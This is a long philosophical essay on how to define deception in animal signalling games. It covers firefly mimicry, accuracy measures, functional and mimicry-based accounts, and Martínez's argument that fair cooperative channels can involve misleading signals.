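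A functional definition doesn't explain how the first rogues, the senders who misuse a signal, appeared. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population (say, 10 percent) misuse a signal. McWhirter's definition depends only on what senders currently do, so it would count these senders as deceptive immediately. Artiga and Paternotte call this a collective error, because the misuse hasn't spread as a result of its effect on receivers. Suppose instead that the mutation had turned only 1 percent of the population into rogues, and that selection had then raised their share to 10 percent. Receivers would face the same signals, but the rogues would now be so common partly because they misled receivers.

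## Deception as a biological function, and the problem of mimicry

Artiga and Paternotte's objection to McWhirter relies on their own historical definition, under which a trait is deceptive if it exists because it misinforms others. History matters most in the field's standard example, the predatory firefly. Once her prey have adapted to her, she is no longer a deceiver under definitions based on accuracy.

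### A male who is better informed

Male *Photinus* fireflies flash as they fly, and both the females of their own species and the predatory *Photuris* females that imitate them flash back from the ground. As an illustration, suppose that a patch of grass contains no female 80 percent of the time, a mate 15 percent of the time and a predator 5 percent of the time. Mates and predators always answer with the same flash, and an empty patch stays dark. When a male sees a flash, the probability of a mate is

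0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75

and the probability of a predator is 0.25. He does well to approach as long as death costs him less than three times what he gains by mating, so the arrangement can be stable.

If a predator sent the flash, it has raised the probability of the true state from 5 to 25 percent. The male's inaccuracy has fallen from 3.00 to 1.39 by the logarithmic rule and from 1.57 to 1.13 by the Brier rule. He is better informed by both measures, so on Fallis and Lewis's original definition the predator hasn't misled him and therefore can't have deceived him.

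As in Fallis and Lewis's new mating game, the signal misleads only while the mimicry is uncommon. By the logarithmic rule, it stops misleading the male once about 16 percent of predators use it, and by the Brier rule once about 39 percent do. At 16 percent, one flash in twenty comes from a predator, compared with one in four when all predators flash. The flash is therefore most dangerous to males when all predators use it, even though it is no longer deceptive by this definition.

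In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) objects that biologists regard this kind of mimicry as a core example of deception. He adds that the male's beliefs become more accurate by any of the usual measures, because the male has correctly ruled out an empty patch. This holds for the figures above but not for every prior. If 40 percent of patches were empty, 50 percent contained a mate and 10 percent contained a predator, a predator's flash would raise the male's Brier inaccuracy from 1.22 to 1.39. This doesn't help the accuracy view much, because whether the predator deceives males would then depend on how common mates are.

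### Whether deception ends once receivers expect it

Zack Davis discusses the same problem in the essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*. In his version, an area is empty with probability 1/2, contains a mate with probability 1/3, and contains a predator with probability 1/6. Before any predator copies the flash, a male who sees it can be certain of a mate. The first mimic's flash therefore lowers his estimate of the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0, although a predator is there. Once males have adapted, they take the flash to indicate a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3, and it no longer makes their beliefs less accurate. Davis compares this to a corporate executive who wondered whether a lie is still a lie if everyone knows that he and his colleagues lie.

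Davis thinks something important survives the adaptation, whatever we call it. People still describe the flash as a mating signal, even though "two-thirds mating, one-third luring prey" would better describe its information. He explains this with Skyrms and Barrett's idea that a signal gets its meaning from the part of the game where sender and receiver share interests. The predator's use of the flash depends on the mates' use, much as a hole depends on the material around it.

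One reader of *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* replied that deception can affect beliefs even when it is expected. Suppose 49 percent of people are good and truthful, 49 percent are evil and truthful, and 2 percent are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether she is good, and she says yes. The probability that she is an evil liar rises from 2 to about 4 percent, so if she is one, your beliefs have become more accurate. But the probability that she is evil has fallen from 51 to about 4 percent, as she intended.

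Whether a receiver has been misled can therefore depend on how we divide up the states, and this is also true in the firefly game. If we distinguish only between a mate being present and absent, a predator's flash lowers the probability of the true state (absent) from 85 to 25 percent, and the male is badly misled. He counts as better informed only if we treat an empty patch and a predator as different states. There is a good reason to separate them, because flying to an empty patch wastes a trip while flying to a predator gets him killed. But there is also a reason to combine them, because he should stay away in both cases.

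Another reader gives an example that doesn't depend on combining states. A man is looking for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, south, east or west. He knows that two thirds of witnesses want to help him and one third want to hinder him. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says it is in the south. He now gives the south a probability of 2/3 and the north 1/3, so he walks in the wrong direction. The probability he gives the true location has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, so by the logarithmic rule the witness has made him better informed. By the Brier rule, his inaccuracy has risen from 0.75 to 0.89. Lewis and Fallis reject the Brier rule, so they would need another measure to say that the witness misled him.

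### What the flash means

Fallis and Lewis changed their account of mimicry in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021). They accept that the receiver learns something true, that he has met either the real thing or a mimic, and they use a new account of propositional content to explain how he is still misled. A signal's propositional content is the condition that must hold for the signal to be true. If the flash means "mate", it is false whenever a predator sends it, however well males have adapted. The difficulty is justifying this reading over "mate or predator", which would make every flash true.

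There are several ways to justify it. Skyrms and Barrett would appeal to the common interests of males and mates. Shea and colleagues' account gives the same answer, because a flash makes both players better off than silence only if the sender is a mate. Birch had proposed a third method in *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014). He takes a signal's content to be the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where each state has its own signal. If mates and predators used different signals, the mates' flash would mean "mate".

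The firefly game has no separating equilibrium, however, because a predator with her own signal would gain by switching to the mates' signal. Artiga and Paternotte (2023) say in *Deception as Mimicry* that Birch's account can instead use the separating equilibrium of the closest game that has one, but this leaves open which game is closest.

The three-state game does have a separating equilibrium, because if each type of female had her own signal and males gave their preferred response to each, no female could gain by changing hers. But at the sender's best equilibrium, terrestrial and amphibious females share signal 1. It could develop into a signal for either type, and neither outcome is closer to the current arrangement than the other. Birch's method therefore does not clearly settle whether signal 1 means "terrestrial", "amphibious" or neither.

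These accounts of content explain how a signal can be false, but they don't measure how much it harms the receiver. Shea and colleagues separately require that the receiver lose. Birch finds this puzzling, because writers usually include such a requirement to avoid attributing false content to signals. If a signal's falsehood already explains why it is deceptive, the requirement must serve some other purpose, such as showing that the sender took advantage of the receiver.

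### Traits that exist because they misinform

In their first account, Artiga and Paternotte call a trait or signal deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformative state in another organism, or of keeping that organism from acquiring some information, and actually does so. They use an etiological theory of function, on which a trait's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured them for the pumping. The *Photuris* flash has the function of misinforming males if earlier predators that flashed got more food because males took them for mates.

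Intentions can also supply functions. A person who tells a lie for the first time gives that sentence the function of causing a false belief, even though the sentence has no evolutionary history. Training might similarly supply functions in an AI system. A monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms the others, but such mistakes aren't why alarm calls exist. Defining deception by function therefore separates it from error without requiring the sender to benefit.

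The requirement also applies clearly to the mixed equilibrium of the three-state game, where Fallis and Lewis call the amphibious females' use of signal A deception. These females do no better with A than with B, so selection doesn't favour A for its effect on the male's beliefs. Unless A spread at some earlier stage because it misled males, it doesn't have the function of misleading them.

Artiga and Paternotte's main argument against requiring benefit or harm comes from human lies, which can help or hurt either party. They cite an experiment by Erat and Gneezy in which a fair number of participants told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal cases of this kind, so they imagined one. Some monkeys acquire a mutation that lets them detect an elusive predator, and they warn the group with an existing alarm call for a different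 predator. The others flee in a way that doesn't quite suit the danger but is better than staying put, while the caller draws the predator's attention. The trait could spread if it saved enough of the caller's relatives.

Fallis and Lewis can accommodate the monkey example, because they count a benefit to the sender's genes as a benefit to the sender. They concede that a framework of costs and benefits may not capture intentional human lies from which the liar gains nothing. The imagined call is also a doubtful example of deception. If monkeys regularly use it for both predators, it may have come to mean "one of the two predators is near". Artiga and Paternotte reply that the group's escape response still suits only the original predator, but that seems to show that the call is imprecise, not false.

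Artiga and Paternotte leave benefits and harms out of their definition of deception, but they accept that biologists largely look for these to establish a deceptive function in practice. Traits usually spread because they benefit their bearers, and misinformed animals usually act less well, so a pattern of benefits and harms is good evidence of deception even if deception doesn't require one. Their definition adds the historical claim that the trait persisted because it misinformed.

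Artiga and Paternotte argue that recent selection is enough to give a trait a deceptive function. They are replying to the possible objection that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire functions, because their victims keep evolving better ways to detect them. Some male scorpion flies, for example, imitate females to get the insects that other males offer before mating, and then give these insects to real females. The trick works only while it is fairly uncommon, but it is still an adaptation. Artiga and Paternotte admit that there is no principled answer to how recent the selection has to be.

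### Ambiguous signals and white lies

The functional account doesn't by itself determine whether the firefly's flash is deceptive, because it requires a misinformative state without defining one. Insects may be incapable of such a state if it has to be a false belief, and if it only has to make the receiver's probabilities less accurate, the adapted male isn't misinformed. Skyrms's measure gives the desired result that the male is misinformed, since the flash raises the probability of a mate when there is none, but Birch argues that combining this measure with the functional account makes deception far too common.

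A functional definition can count a signal as deceptive when the sender simply has too few signals to choose from. In Fallis and Lewis's new mating game, terrestrial females have their own signal, while amphibious and aquatic females have to share one. When an aquatic female sends the shared signal, it raises the probability that she is amphibious, which counts as misinformation on Skyrms's measure. If the signal persisted because of the state it produces in males, it is deceptive on the functional definition. But she has no better signal, and her interests match the male's exactly. The male responds by going to the beach, where he and an aquatic female both get their highest payoff of 10 in this game, unlike in the three-state game.

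On Birch's alternative definition, a signal sent in one state is deceptive if the receiver responds as he does only because that response is beneficial in a different state, which the signal makes more probable. The sender must also be following a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because of the payoffs, to anyone, from the receiver's response in the actual state.

Male fireflies approach a flash because approaching mates has led to offspring. Approaching predators has done nothing to preserve the habit, so the predator's flash is deceptive even if males have fully adapted to it. In the new mating game, males respond to the shared signal by going to the beach because this gives them a payoff of 10 with aquatic females. An aquatic female who sends the signal therefore doesn't deceive them, since the benefit of meeting females like her explains their response.

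Birch calls his condition exploitation, but it doesn't require the receiver to lose anything. His example is the southern pied babbler, which Raihani, Ridley and their colleagues have studied in the Kalahari Desert. Adults give a purr call when they feed nestlings, and by 14 days old the nestlings have learned to associate the call with food. They respond more when they are hungry, and they learn the association faster if researchers play a recording of the call at every feed. After the young have left the nest, adults with no food to give also purr in the minutes after an alarm call, and the young birds come towards them and away from the predator.

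On Birch's account, the adults deceive the young birds, which come because approaching a purring adult has previously brought them food. The deception is cooperative. It would also be altruistic if calling lowered the adult's own chances of surviving and reproducing, but Birch says the evidence doesn't establish this. This is the only convincing example of cooperative deception he has found. He suspects such cases are rare because the sender has to know more than the receiver about both the state of the world and the best response to it, which is likely mainly when adults signal to their inexperienced young.

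The example depends on a hard-to-test claim about the young birds' history. If those that ignored the purr after an alarm were eaten more often, selection could have favoured birds that readily learn to associate the call with food. Their escape from predators would then help explain why they respond, and Birch's condition might not hold. The observations he cites show that the birds learn this association, but not that food is the only reason the ability evolved.

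It is similarly uncertain whether signal 1 is exploitative in the three-state game. A male who goes to the beach gets 8 from both types of female, but selection works on differences between alternatives, so the answer depends on what males did before. If they originally went to the water, going to the beach after signal 1 gained them 8 with terrestrial females and lost them 2 with amphibious ones. The habit would have spread only because of terrestrial females, and amphibious females would be exploiting it. If males originally went to dry land, the roles would be reversed. Males and females now do the same things and get the same payoffs under either history.

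### Deception as copying

Artiga and Paternotte accept Birch's criticism and revise their account in *Deception as Mimicry*. They now require the trait to cause a false representation. By a representation they mean a state of the receiver that is about the world and can be accurate or inaccurate, and it needn't involve concepts or beliefs. They also drop the suggestion that keeping another organism from acquiring information might be enough for deception, so hiding the truth no longer counts.

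Artiga and Paternotte then treat deception as a kind of mimicry, reversing the usual view that mimicry is a kind of deception. A trait mimics a model if its function is to produce the same representation in the receiver as the model would, by partly copying the model. The mimicry is deceptive if the trait's function is to produce a false representation. The *Photuris* flash partly copies a *Photinus* female's flash, and its function is to make the male represent a mate where there is none. Monarch and viceroy butterflies also resemble each other, but both taste bad, so a bird that avoids either is not mistaken about its taste. The resemblance keeps the bird from telling them apart, which they classify as hiding the truth.

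Their notion of a model is very broad. One caterpillar looks like a snake but not like any particular species of snake. A liar who uses a sentence nobody has ever uttered still copies what an honest speaker would say if the sentence were true. The account also covers deception without signals, such as a stick insect's resemblance to a branch.

The idea of mimicry fits the simple games well. In the new mating game, an amphibious female copies the terrestrial females' signal, which males already associate with that type, and benefits from their mistake. In the three-state game, however, signal 1 doesn't belong to one type for the other to copy, because terrestrial and amphibious females use it in the same way.

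Artiga and Paternotte argue that signalling games lead theorists to the wrong kind of definition of deception. The players in these models have strategies and payoffs but usually no representations, so theorists define deception in terms of benefits, costs, false signals or unusual strategies. Artiga and Paternotte argue that none of these is essential. For example, if you distrust me, I can deceive you with a true signal by telling you that a dangerous road is dangerous, so that you will think it is safe. On their account, I could be said to copy the liar you think I am.

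The criticism applies fairly to definitions that try to do without content, but it doesn't make the games unnecessary. Artiga and Paternotte need a theory of what the male firefly represents, because if he represents "mate or predator", the predator hasn't caused a false representation. They suggest that biological functions could also determine what he represents, since his internal state might have the function of occurring when a mate is present. They also suggest taking an account of content from the game-theoretic work of Birch, Skyrms and Barrett, or Shea and colleagues. Fallis and Lewis try to include even twigs in the model by treating them as "degenerate senders" whose interests never change.

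If deception requires representations, it is also uncertain whether the simplest organisms can deceive. Artiga and Paternotte say that bacteria can do so only if they have some minimal form of cognition. Otherwise their behaviour only resembles deception, in that it shares common features such as a benefit to the sender and harm to the receiver. Skyrms developed his measure so that he could set this question aside.

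The revised definition still includes no costs or benefits. It excludes the two butterflies because their resemblance produces no falsehood, and would do so even if one species gained far more than the other.

### People who do not know that they mislead

Vladimir Krstić extends the functional account to people who mislead others without intending to. A predatory firefly flashes and food arrives, but she has no idea that she misleads males. Krstić argues that people, too, can be aware of the result of what they do but not of how it works. In one of his examples, women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna, a poisonous plant extract, to enlarge their pupils because they wanted to look beautiful. Later research suggests that men are attracted to large pupils because pupils widen with sexual arousal, so he interprets the practice as working by giving a false impression of arousal. He calls such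 behaviour deceptive, and reserves "deceitful" for behaviour intended to mislead.

Krstić takes his theory of function from Justin Garson, who holds that a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it spread or persist within a population. Since the theory covers persistence as well as reproduction, habits and learned behaviour can have functions too. Krstić identifies the function with the most immediate of these effects. When a hog-nosed snake plays dead, the function of the behaviour is to mislead, and escape from a predator is the result. If the snake misleads a passing animal that was never a threat, it still deceives that animal, although neither gains or loses anything.

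The history is harder to establish in the belladonna case. The practice may have persisted because men formed a false impression of what the women felt, or because they found large pupils attractive without forming any such impression. Women would have had the same reason to continue in either case, but they would have deceived men only in the first. We can't decide between the two from belladonna's popularity alone, because we would need to know what the men's response represented.

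## The objection that fair cooperation is counted as deception

Each of the definitions so far applies to a single signal or trait. In *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), Martínez objects that a single signal can't show whether a sender is taking advantage of a receiver, because both players' payoffs depend on the whole channel from states to acts. He describes a channel for the three-state game that seems fair to both players, and shows that the players can produce it with signals that are deceptive by Skyrms's definition and misleading by Fallis and Lewis's.

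Martínez agrees that misleading someone for one's own benefit is an important part of what we mean by deception, and he doesn't want to replace Skyrms's definition. But he disputes that a sender who does this must be manipulating the receiver, since she may be doing her part in an arrangement that serves them both.

### Encoders, decoders and distortion

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, describes how an encoder turns a message into a signal and a decoder turns the signal back into a message. Martínez points out that senders and receivers do the same job. The sender encodes the state as a signal, and the receiver decodes the signal as an act. Together, their strategies determine how likely each act is in each state:

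Pr(act | state) = the sum over all signals of Pr(signal | state) × Pr(act | signal)

These probabilities make up the channel, which the published version of the paper calls a code. The channel's rate is the mutual information between states and acts, written I(S; A).

Some errors in communication matter more than others. A distortion measure expresses this by giving each pair of original and decoded messages a number, with 0 for a perfect result. In a signalling game, the payoffs already contain this information. If a player gets payoff p from an act in some state, Martínez defines the distortion as

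d = (highest payoff − p) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

where the highest and lowest payoffs are those in that player's whole table. In the three-state game, both players' payoffs run from 0 to 10, so a payoff of 8 has a distortion of 0.2. The same outcome can have different distortions for the two players. If an amphibious female mates on the beach, the distortion is 0 for her and 0.2 for the male. If they mate in the water, it is 0.8 for her and 0 for him.

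The rate-distortion function gives the least information that the acts must carry about the states to keep the average distortion at or below a target D:

R(D) = the minimum of I(S; A) over all channels with average distortion of at most D

Martínez illustrates this with a game of fully shared interests. There are three equally likely states, each with one right act that gives both players 1, and every other act gives them 0. Without any information, the receiver is wrong two times out of three, so the average distortion is 2/3. Eliminating all errors takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Equal reductions in distortion require more information as distortion falls. Halving it from 2/3 to 1/3 takes a third of a bit, and reducing it from 1/3 to 0 takes another 1.25 bits.

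When interests are only partly shared, there are two distortion measures and two targets. The information theorist Richard Blahut had suggested in 1972 that engineers might need to design one code for two users with different needs, and Martínez applies the idea to the sender and receiver. If D_S is the sender's target and D_R is the receiver's, then

R(D_S, D_R) = the minimum of I(S; A) over all channels that meet both targets

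This function depends only on the probabilities of the states and the payoffs, so it describes the problem the players face before either has adopted a strategy. Skyrms's measure of information can't do this, because it needs the sender's strategy and leaves out the payoffs. Martínez thinks this is why writers on deception see conflict where he sees two players looking for a good joint solution.

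### The efficient outcomes

No channel in the three-state game gives both players a distortion of 0, because the female and the male have different favourite outcomes in states 1 and 2. Martínez therefore looks at the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither player can do better without the other doing worse.

On this frontier, the male always takes an aquatic female to the water. He takes each of the other females either to the beach, which she prefers, or to the place that he prefers. Each time he chooses the beach, she gains 8 and he loses 2. The frontier is therefore a straight line from the sender's best equilibrium to the receiver's best equilibrium, and Martínez suggests three points between them that a fully cooperative team might choose:

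| Outcome | Sender's distortion | Receiver's distortion | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's best equilibrium | 0 | 0.133 | 10 | 8.67 |
| Closest to zero distortion for both | 0.031 | 0.125 | 9.69 | 8.75 |
| Equal distortion | 0.107 | 0.107 | 8.93 | 8.93 |
| Midpoint | 0.267 | 0.067 | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Receiver's best equilibrium | 0.533 | 0 | 4.67 | 10 |

The second row corrects what seems to be a mistake in Martínez's figures. The frontier is the line D_S + 4D_R = 8/15, and the point on it closest to (0, 0) is (8/255, 32/255), or about (0.031, 0.125). Martínez gives the distortions at this point as 0.017 and 0.130 in both the preprint and the published version. He also says that the receiver does only 2.5 percent worse at the sender's best equilibrium than at this point. With the corrected figures, the receiver's distortion is about 6 percent higher at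 that equilibrium, but the receiver's payoff is less than 1 percent lower. The correction doesn't affect the argument, which relies mainly on the midpoint.

Martínez says that at the midpoint both players get "exactly the same payback" from their channel. This is true in the sense that each is halfway between their best and worst payoffs on the frontier, but not of the payoffs themselves, since the female falls 2.67 short of her maximum and the male only 0.67 short of his.

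Other ideas of fairness lead to different points. The Nash bargaining solution, a well-known rule, picks the outcome with the highest product of the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If they would get the silence baseline, the female gains 6 and the male gains 2 at the sender's best equilibrium, for a product of 12, compared with 8.9 at the midpoint. The rule therefore picks the equilibrium that Skyrms uses as his example of deception. Martínez also considers that equilibrium a very good solution for both players, but he doesn't want his argument to depend on this view.

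### How the midpoint comes to involve misleading signals

To show that a fair outcome can involve deceptive signals, Martínez uses a channel with these probabilities:

| | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial (state 1) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Amphibious (state 2) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Aquatic (state 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average payoff is 7.6 for a terrestrial female, 4.4 for an amphibious one and 10 for an aquatic one, or 7.33 overall. The male averages 8.6, 9.4 and 10 with the three types, or 9.33 overall.

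One way to produce this channel is to let the females do all the randomizing. The male always goes to dry land after signal 1, to the water after signal 2 and to the beach after signal 3, while the females send the three signals with the probabilities in the table. A terrestrial female, for example, sends signal 1 three times out of ten and signal 3 otherwise.

By Bayes's rule, the probability that a female who sends signal 3 is amphibious is 0.3 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 0.3. The signal changes the male's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the female is amphibious, signal 3 slightly lowers his probability for the true state and greatly raises his probability for a false one. She gets 10 on the beach instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10, so all of Skyrms's conditions hold.

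Signal 3 is also misleading by the accuracy measures that Fallis and Lewis consider. When the female is amphibious, the signal raises the male's Brier inaccuracy from 0.67 to 0.98 and his logarithmic inaccuracy from 1.10 to 1.20. Martínez finds that a third measure, the spherical rule, gives the same result.

At the sender's best equilibrium, by contrast, no signal misleads the male by the Brier or the logarithmic rule, and he gets 8.67. At the midpoint, an amphibious female misleads him with signal 3, on one occasion in ten overall, but he gets 9.33. If the accuracy test were meant to identify arrangements that are bad for receivers, it would flag the wrong one of these two.

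A small change to the females' strategy strengthens the objection. If amphibious females sent signal 3 four times out of ten instead of three, they would get more and the male would get less. But the probability that a sender of signal 3 is amphibious would be 0.4 / 1.1, or 0.36, which is higher than the 1/3 he started with. By the logarithmic rule, signal 3 would no longer mislead him, even though the females would be gaining more at his expense.

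Signal 2 meets only the part of Skyrms's definition that requires a signal to be misleading, although Martínez also calls it deceptive. Amphibious and aquatic females both send signal 2, so in each case it raises the probability of a false state. The male responds by going to the water, as he would if he knew the female's type. She gains nothing and he loses nothing compared with full disclosure, so signal 2 is misinformation but not deception.

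Fallis and Lewis could also question whether an amphibious female benefits from misleading the male with signal 3. She benefits from sending it, since it earns her 10 and signal 2 would earn her only 2. But the male would go to the beach even if the signal left the two types equally likely, so her 10 doesn't depend on misleading him. Martínez himself remarks that measures of misleadingness ignore payoffs, and suggests that being misled about the stakes may matter more to a receiver than being misled about the probabilities.

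### The same payoffs without misleading anyone

Martínez notes that the players can produce any channel in at least two ways. The sender can do all the randomizing, as above, or she can give every state its own signal and leave the randomizing to the receiver. In the truthful version of the midpoint, each female announces her type. The male then takes a terrestrial female to the beach seven times out of ten and to dry land otherwise. He takes an amphibious female to the beach three times out of ten and to the water otherwise.

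The probabilities of the acts and payoffs in each state are the same as before. But each signal now makes the true state certain, so no signal is misleading or deceptive by any definition that depends on the receiver's probabilities. Whether the midpoint involves deception therefore depends on which player randomizes, and we can't tell from the channel which player that is.

Whether signal 3 is misleading also depends on the figures of 0.7 and 0.3 being unequal. Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females each send signal 3 half the time and a signal unique to their type the other half, while aquatic females always send a signal unique to theirs. The average payoffs are again 7.33 and 9.33. After signal 3, the male's probabilities are (1/2, 1/2, 0), the same as at the sender's best equilibrium, so the signal isn't misleading by the Brier or the logarithmic rule.

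Martínez doesn't explain why he chose unequal figures, but they are almost exactly the ones that require the least information. Among channels with the midpoint's payoffs, the rate is lowest if the male takes terrestrial females to the beach with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71) and amphibious females with probability 0.29. The male also goes to the water with aquatic females, so taking an amphibious female there reveals less about her type than taking a terrestrial female to dry land does. The rate is about 0.74 bits for Martínez's channel and 0.79 for the equal one. That difference might matter to an engineer with a narrow channel, but in cheap talk signals don't directly affect payoffs, so the players have no reason to accept a misleading signal to save 0.05 bits.

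Sobel's definition gives a different result for the equal version. It counts signal 3 as deceptive because an amphibious female who sends it could have made her type certain by sending her own signal. The pooled signal at the sender's best equilibrium needn't be deceptive, because the females there may have no such alternative. So a female can count as deceptive if she reveals her type half the time, but not if she never reveals it. This makes some sense for judging an individual choice, because a female who sends signal 3 has an honest option and doesn't take it. It would be a strange way to judge which population treats males better.

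Content-based definitions may avoid the problem. If signal 3 means "terrestrial or amphibious", it is true whenever a female sends it, so Artiga and Paternotte would presumably say that she hides the truth without deceiving. But Shea and colleagues' account can't assign the signal this meaning, because the midpoint isn't an equilibrium.

### Who gives something up

According to Martínez, the only equilibria on the Pareto frontier are its two endpoints. At the midpoint, at least one player could do better by changing strategy alone, but which one depends on how the players produce the channel.

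If the females randomize, a terrestrial or amphibious female often sends a signal that earns her only 2, though she could always get 10 by sending signal 3. It is odd to say that she exploits the male when she gives up an average of 2.67 per round for his benefit. It is also hard to agree with Martínez that the receiver must offset any manipulation by the sender with an equal amount of his own, since the male only plays his best response to each of the three signals.

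If the females are truthful and the male randomizes, he gives up an average of 0.67 by going to the beach with females whose type he knows. With Martínez's unequal figures, an amphibious female also gives something up by signalling honestly. She averages 4.4, but she would average 7 if she claimed to be terrestrial, because the male would then take her to the beach seven times out of ten. With equal figures she would do worse by lying, because honesty earns her 6 and the false claim would earn her 5.

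The players can also reach the midpoint's payoffs by taking turns. Suppose they use the sender's best equilibrium in the first half of the breeding season and the receiver's best equilibrium in the second half. If both sexes can tell which half it is, nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and the average payoffs over the season are 7.33 and 9.33. Martínez is right that the midpoint isn't an equilibrium of a single round, but a population could sustain its payoffs on average by alternating in this way.

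All of these arrangements have the same average payoffs:

| Arrangement | Share of signals deceptive for Skyrms | Share misleading by both accuracy rules | Who could gain by changing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females randomize, 0.7 and 0.3 | 1/10 | 1/10 | Females |
| Females randomize equally | 1/3 | 0 | Females |
| Females truthful, male randomizes, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Females truthful, male randomizes equally | 0 | 0 | Male |
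| The sexes take turns | 1/3 | 0 | Neither |

The objection is much stronger against Skyrms than against Fallis and Lewis. Taking turns is stable and gives both players the same payoffs as the midpoint, yet a third of the signals are deceptive by Skyrms's definition. In the table, only the arrangement with unequal figures and randomizing females is misleading by both accuracy rules, and selfish females would abandon it.

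Skyrms could still deny that a fair overall result shows that nobody was deceived along the way. Two card players who cheat each other equally often may break even, but they both cheat. Martínez could reply that card games have rules that determine what counts as cheating, whereas a signalling game has only strategies and payoffs. If the sender breaks no rule and the receiver gets a fair share, it is hard to see what the charge of manipulation adds. This reply seems right about manipulation, but it doesn't show that the signals aren't deceptive, and Martínez doesn't claim that it does.

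Le Treust and Tomala (2020), in *Point-to-Point Strategic Communication*, show how much Martínez's analysis assumes about cooperation. They study an encoder and a decoder with different distortion measures in four situations. In one, which is essentially Martínez's problem, the two cooperate and can reach any pair of distortions for which some mapping from states to acts requires no more information than the channel between them can carry. In the others, the encoder commits to a strategy and the decoder responds, the decoder commits and the encoder responds, or neither can commit and they must reach an equilibrium.

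In the three-state game, a sender who could commit would pool states 1 and 2 and get 10 in every state. A receiver who could commit would promise to choose his favourite act for every state that the sender reports. She would then have no reason to lie, and he would get 10 every time. Commitment thus leads to one end of the frontier or the other, and so does efficient play without commitment. To settle on the midpoint in a single round, the players need a way to make and keep an agreement. Martínez describes the midpoint as the choice of a cooperative team designing a code, but the females and males in this game aren't a team, and evolution doesn't design codes for the benefit of both sides.

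### Whether receivers can manipulate senders

Martínez also argues that if the sender is manipulating the receiver at the sender's best equilibrium, the receiver must be manipulating the sender at the receiver's best equilibrium. In that equilibrium, terrestrial females send signal 1 and the other two types send signal 2. The male responds to signal 1 by going to dry land and to signal 2 by going to the water. He gets 10 every time, while the females average 4.67.

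The two equilibria convey the same amount of information, 0.92 bits, and each gives one player the maximum payoff and leaves the other with less. The receiver can't deceive the sender, because only the sender sends signals, but Martínez says the receiver can manipulate the sender by granting or withholding acts that she wants. Martínez thinks we should say either that the receiver manipulates the sender at the receiver's best equilibrium, or that neither player manipulates the other at either equilibrium.

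If manipulation were measured only by how unequal the payoffs are, the receiver would be more manipulative than the sender. The female (the sender) gets 5.33 less than her maximum at the receiver's best equilibrium, while the male (the receiver) gets only 1.33 less than his at the sender's best equilibrium. Theories of deception that cover only senders leave out this difference.

But the two equilibria also differ in a way the payoffs don't capture. At the sender's best equilibrium, the male goes to the beach only because he doesn't know the female's type. At the receiver's best equilibrium, nobody's choice depends on ignorance in this way. If a female learned exactly how males respond to each signal, she would still send the same one, because a terrestrial or amphibious female who switched would get 0 instead of 2. The male gets the outcome he prefers because he chooses the act, and he doesn't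 need to keep anyone uninformed.

This difference gives us a reason to describe withholding an act and withholding information differently, but it doesn't prove that the sender is doing anything wrong. A buyer who refuses to pay more than a certain price may get the same deal as one who hides how much he can afford, and we might object to either or neither. Martínez shows that receivers also have power over the outcome, but he needs a further argument that withholding an act and withholding information are the same kind of manipulation.

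Both equilibria carry 0.92 bits of information, but that can't settle the question, because the information is about different things. At the sender's best equilibrium, the male learns whether a female is aquatic. At the receiver's best equilibrium, he learns whether she is terrestrial, which is all he needs to know to choose his favourite act. Martínez observes that the sender's best equilibrium is as informative as any efficient outcome needs to be. This is a weak defence of the sender, because he accepts that some facts are worth more than others, and worth different amounts to each player.

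### Maps that inform and maps that control

Zack Davis discusses the symmetry between sender and receiver in the essay *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*. He agrees that there is no mathematical difference between a statement and a command. A signal is something that changes how acts depend on states, and both players influence that dependence.

His example is a public health agency during a pandemic. Masks are scarce, and the agency fears that panic buying would leave doctors without them, so it advises the public not to get them. This advice looks dishonest if we take it as an attempt to tell people how to avoid disease, but if we consider only the channel from states of the world to acts, the agency may just be choosing the signal with the best consequences.

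Davis doesn't reject the idea of deception. He argues that we can compare a signal to a map and ask what somebody made the map for. Some maps are meant to show the parts of the territory that matter for a decision, while others are meant to control what somebody else decides. Agents with different interests will naturally put different things on a shared map, but the two purposes are still different.

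We can apply this distinction to the three-state game. Suppose the females have only two signals, so they have to leave something out. The male would do best if they separated terrestrial females from the rest, which would give him 10. At the sender's best equilibrium, they separate aquatic females from the rest, and he gets 8.67. Both codes use two signals and convey 0.92 bits, so a shortage of signals can't explain what the females leave out. They use the code that suits them, even though the other would help him more.

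The distinction is harder to apply to purposes in an evolving population. Selection favours a signal because of what it does for the sender, or for her genes, even when it informs the receiver perfectly. A female who reveals her type at the receiver's best equilibrium does so because any other signal would earn her less. Her signal controls the male's behaviour as much as a pooled signal does, but she gets the act she wants by giving him the information he needs, whereas a female who pools gets it by withholding that information. We can tell these cases apart from the strategies and payoffs, but Davis's words "optimized to" suggest that we would need to know the history.

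Readers of his essay replied that the mask example leaves out too much. One pointed out that the agency loses credibility, and with it some of its influence over how people respond to its next message. This reader argued that people disapprove of lying because it leads others to withhold cooperation in later rounds, which usually leaves everyone worse off. The midpoint channel can't show this because it describes average payoffs in a game where the receiver's response is fixed. The objection applies best to signals that receivers can later check, but the pooled signal in the three-state game would pass such a check.

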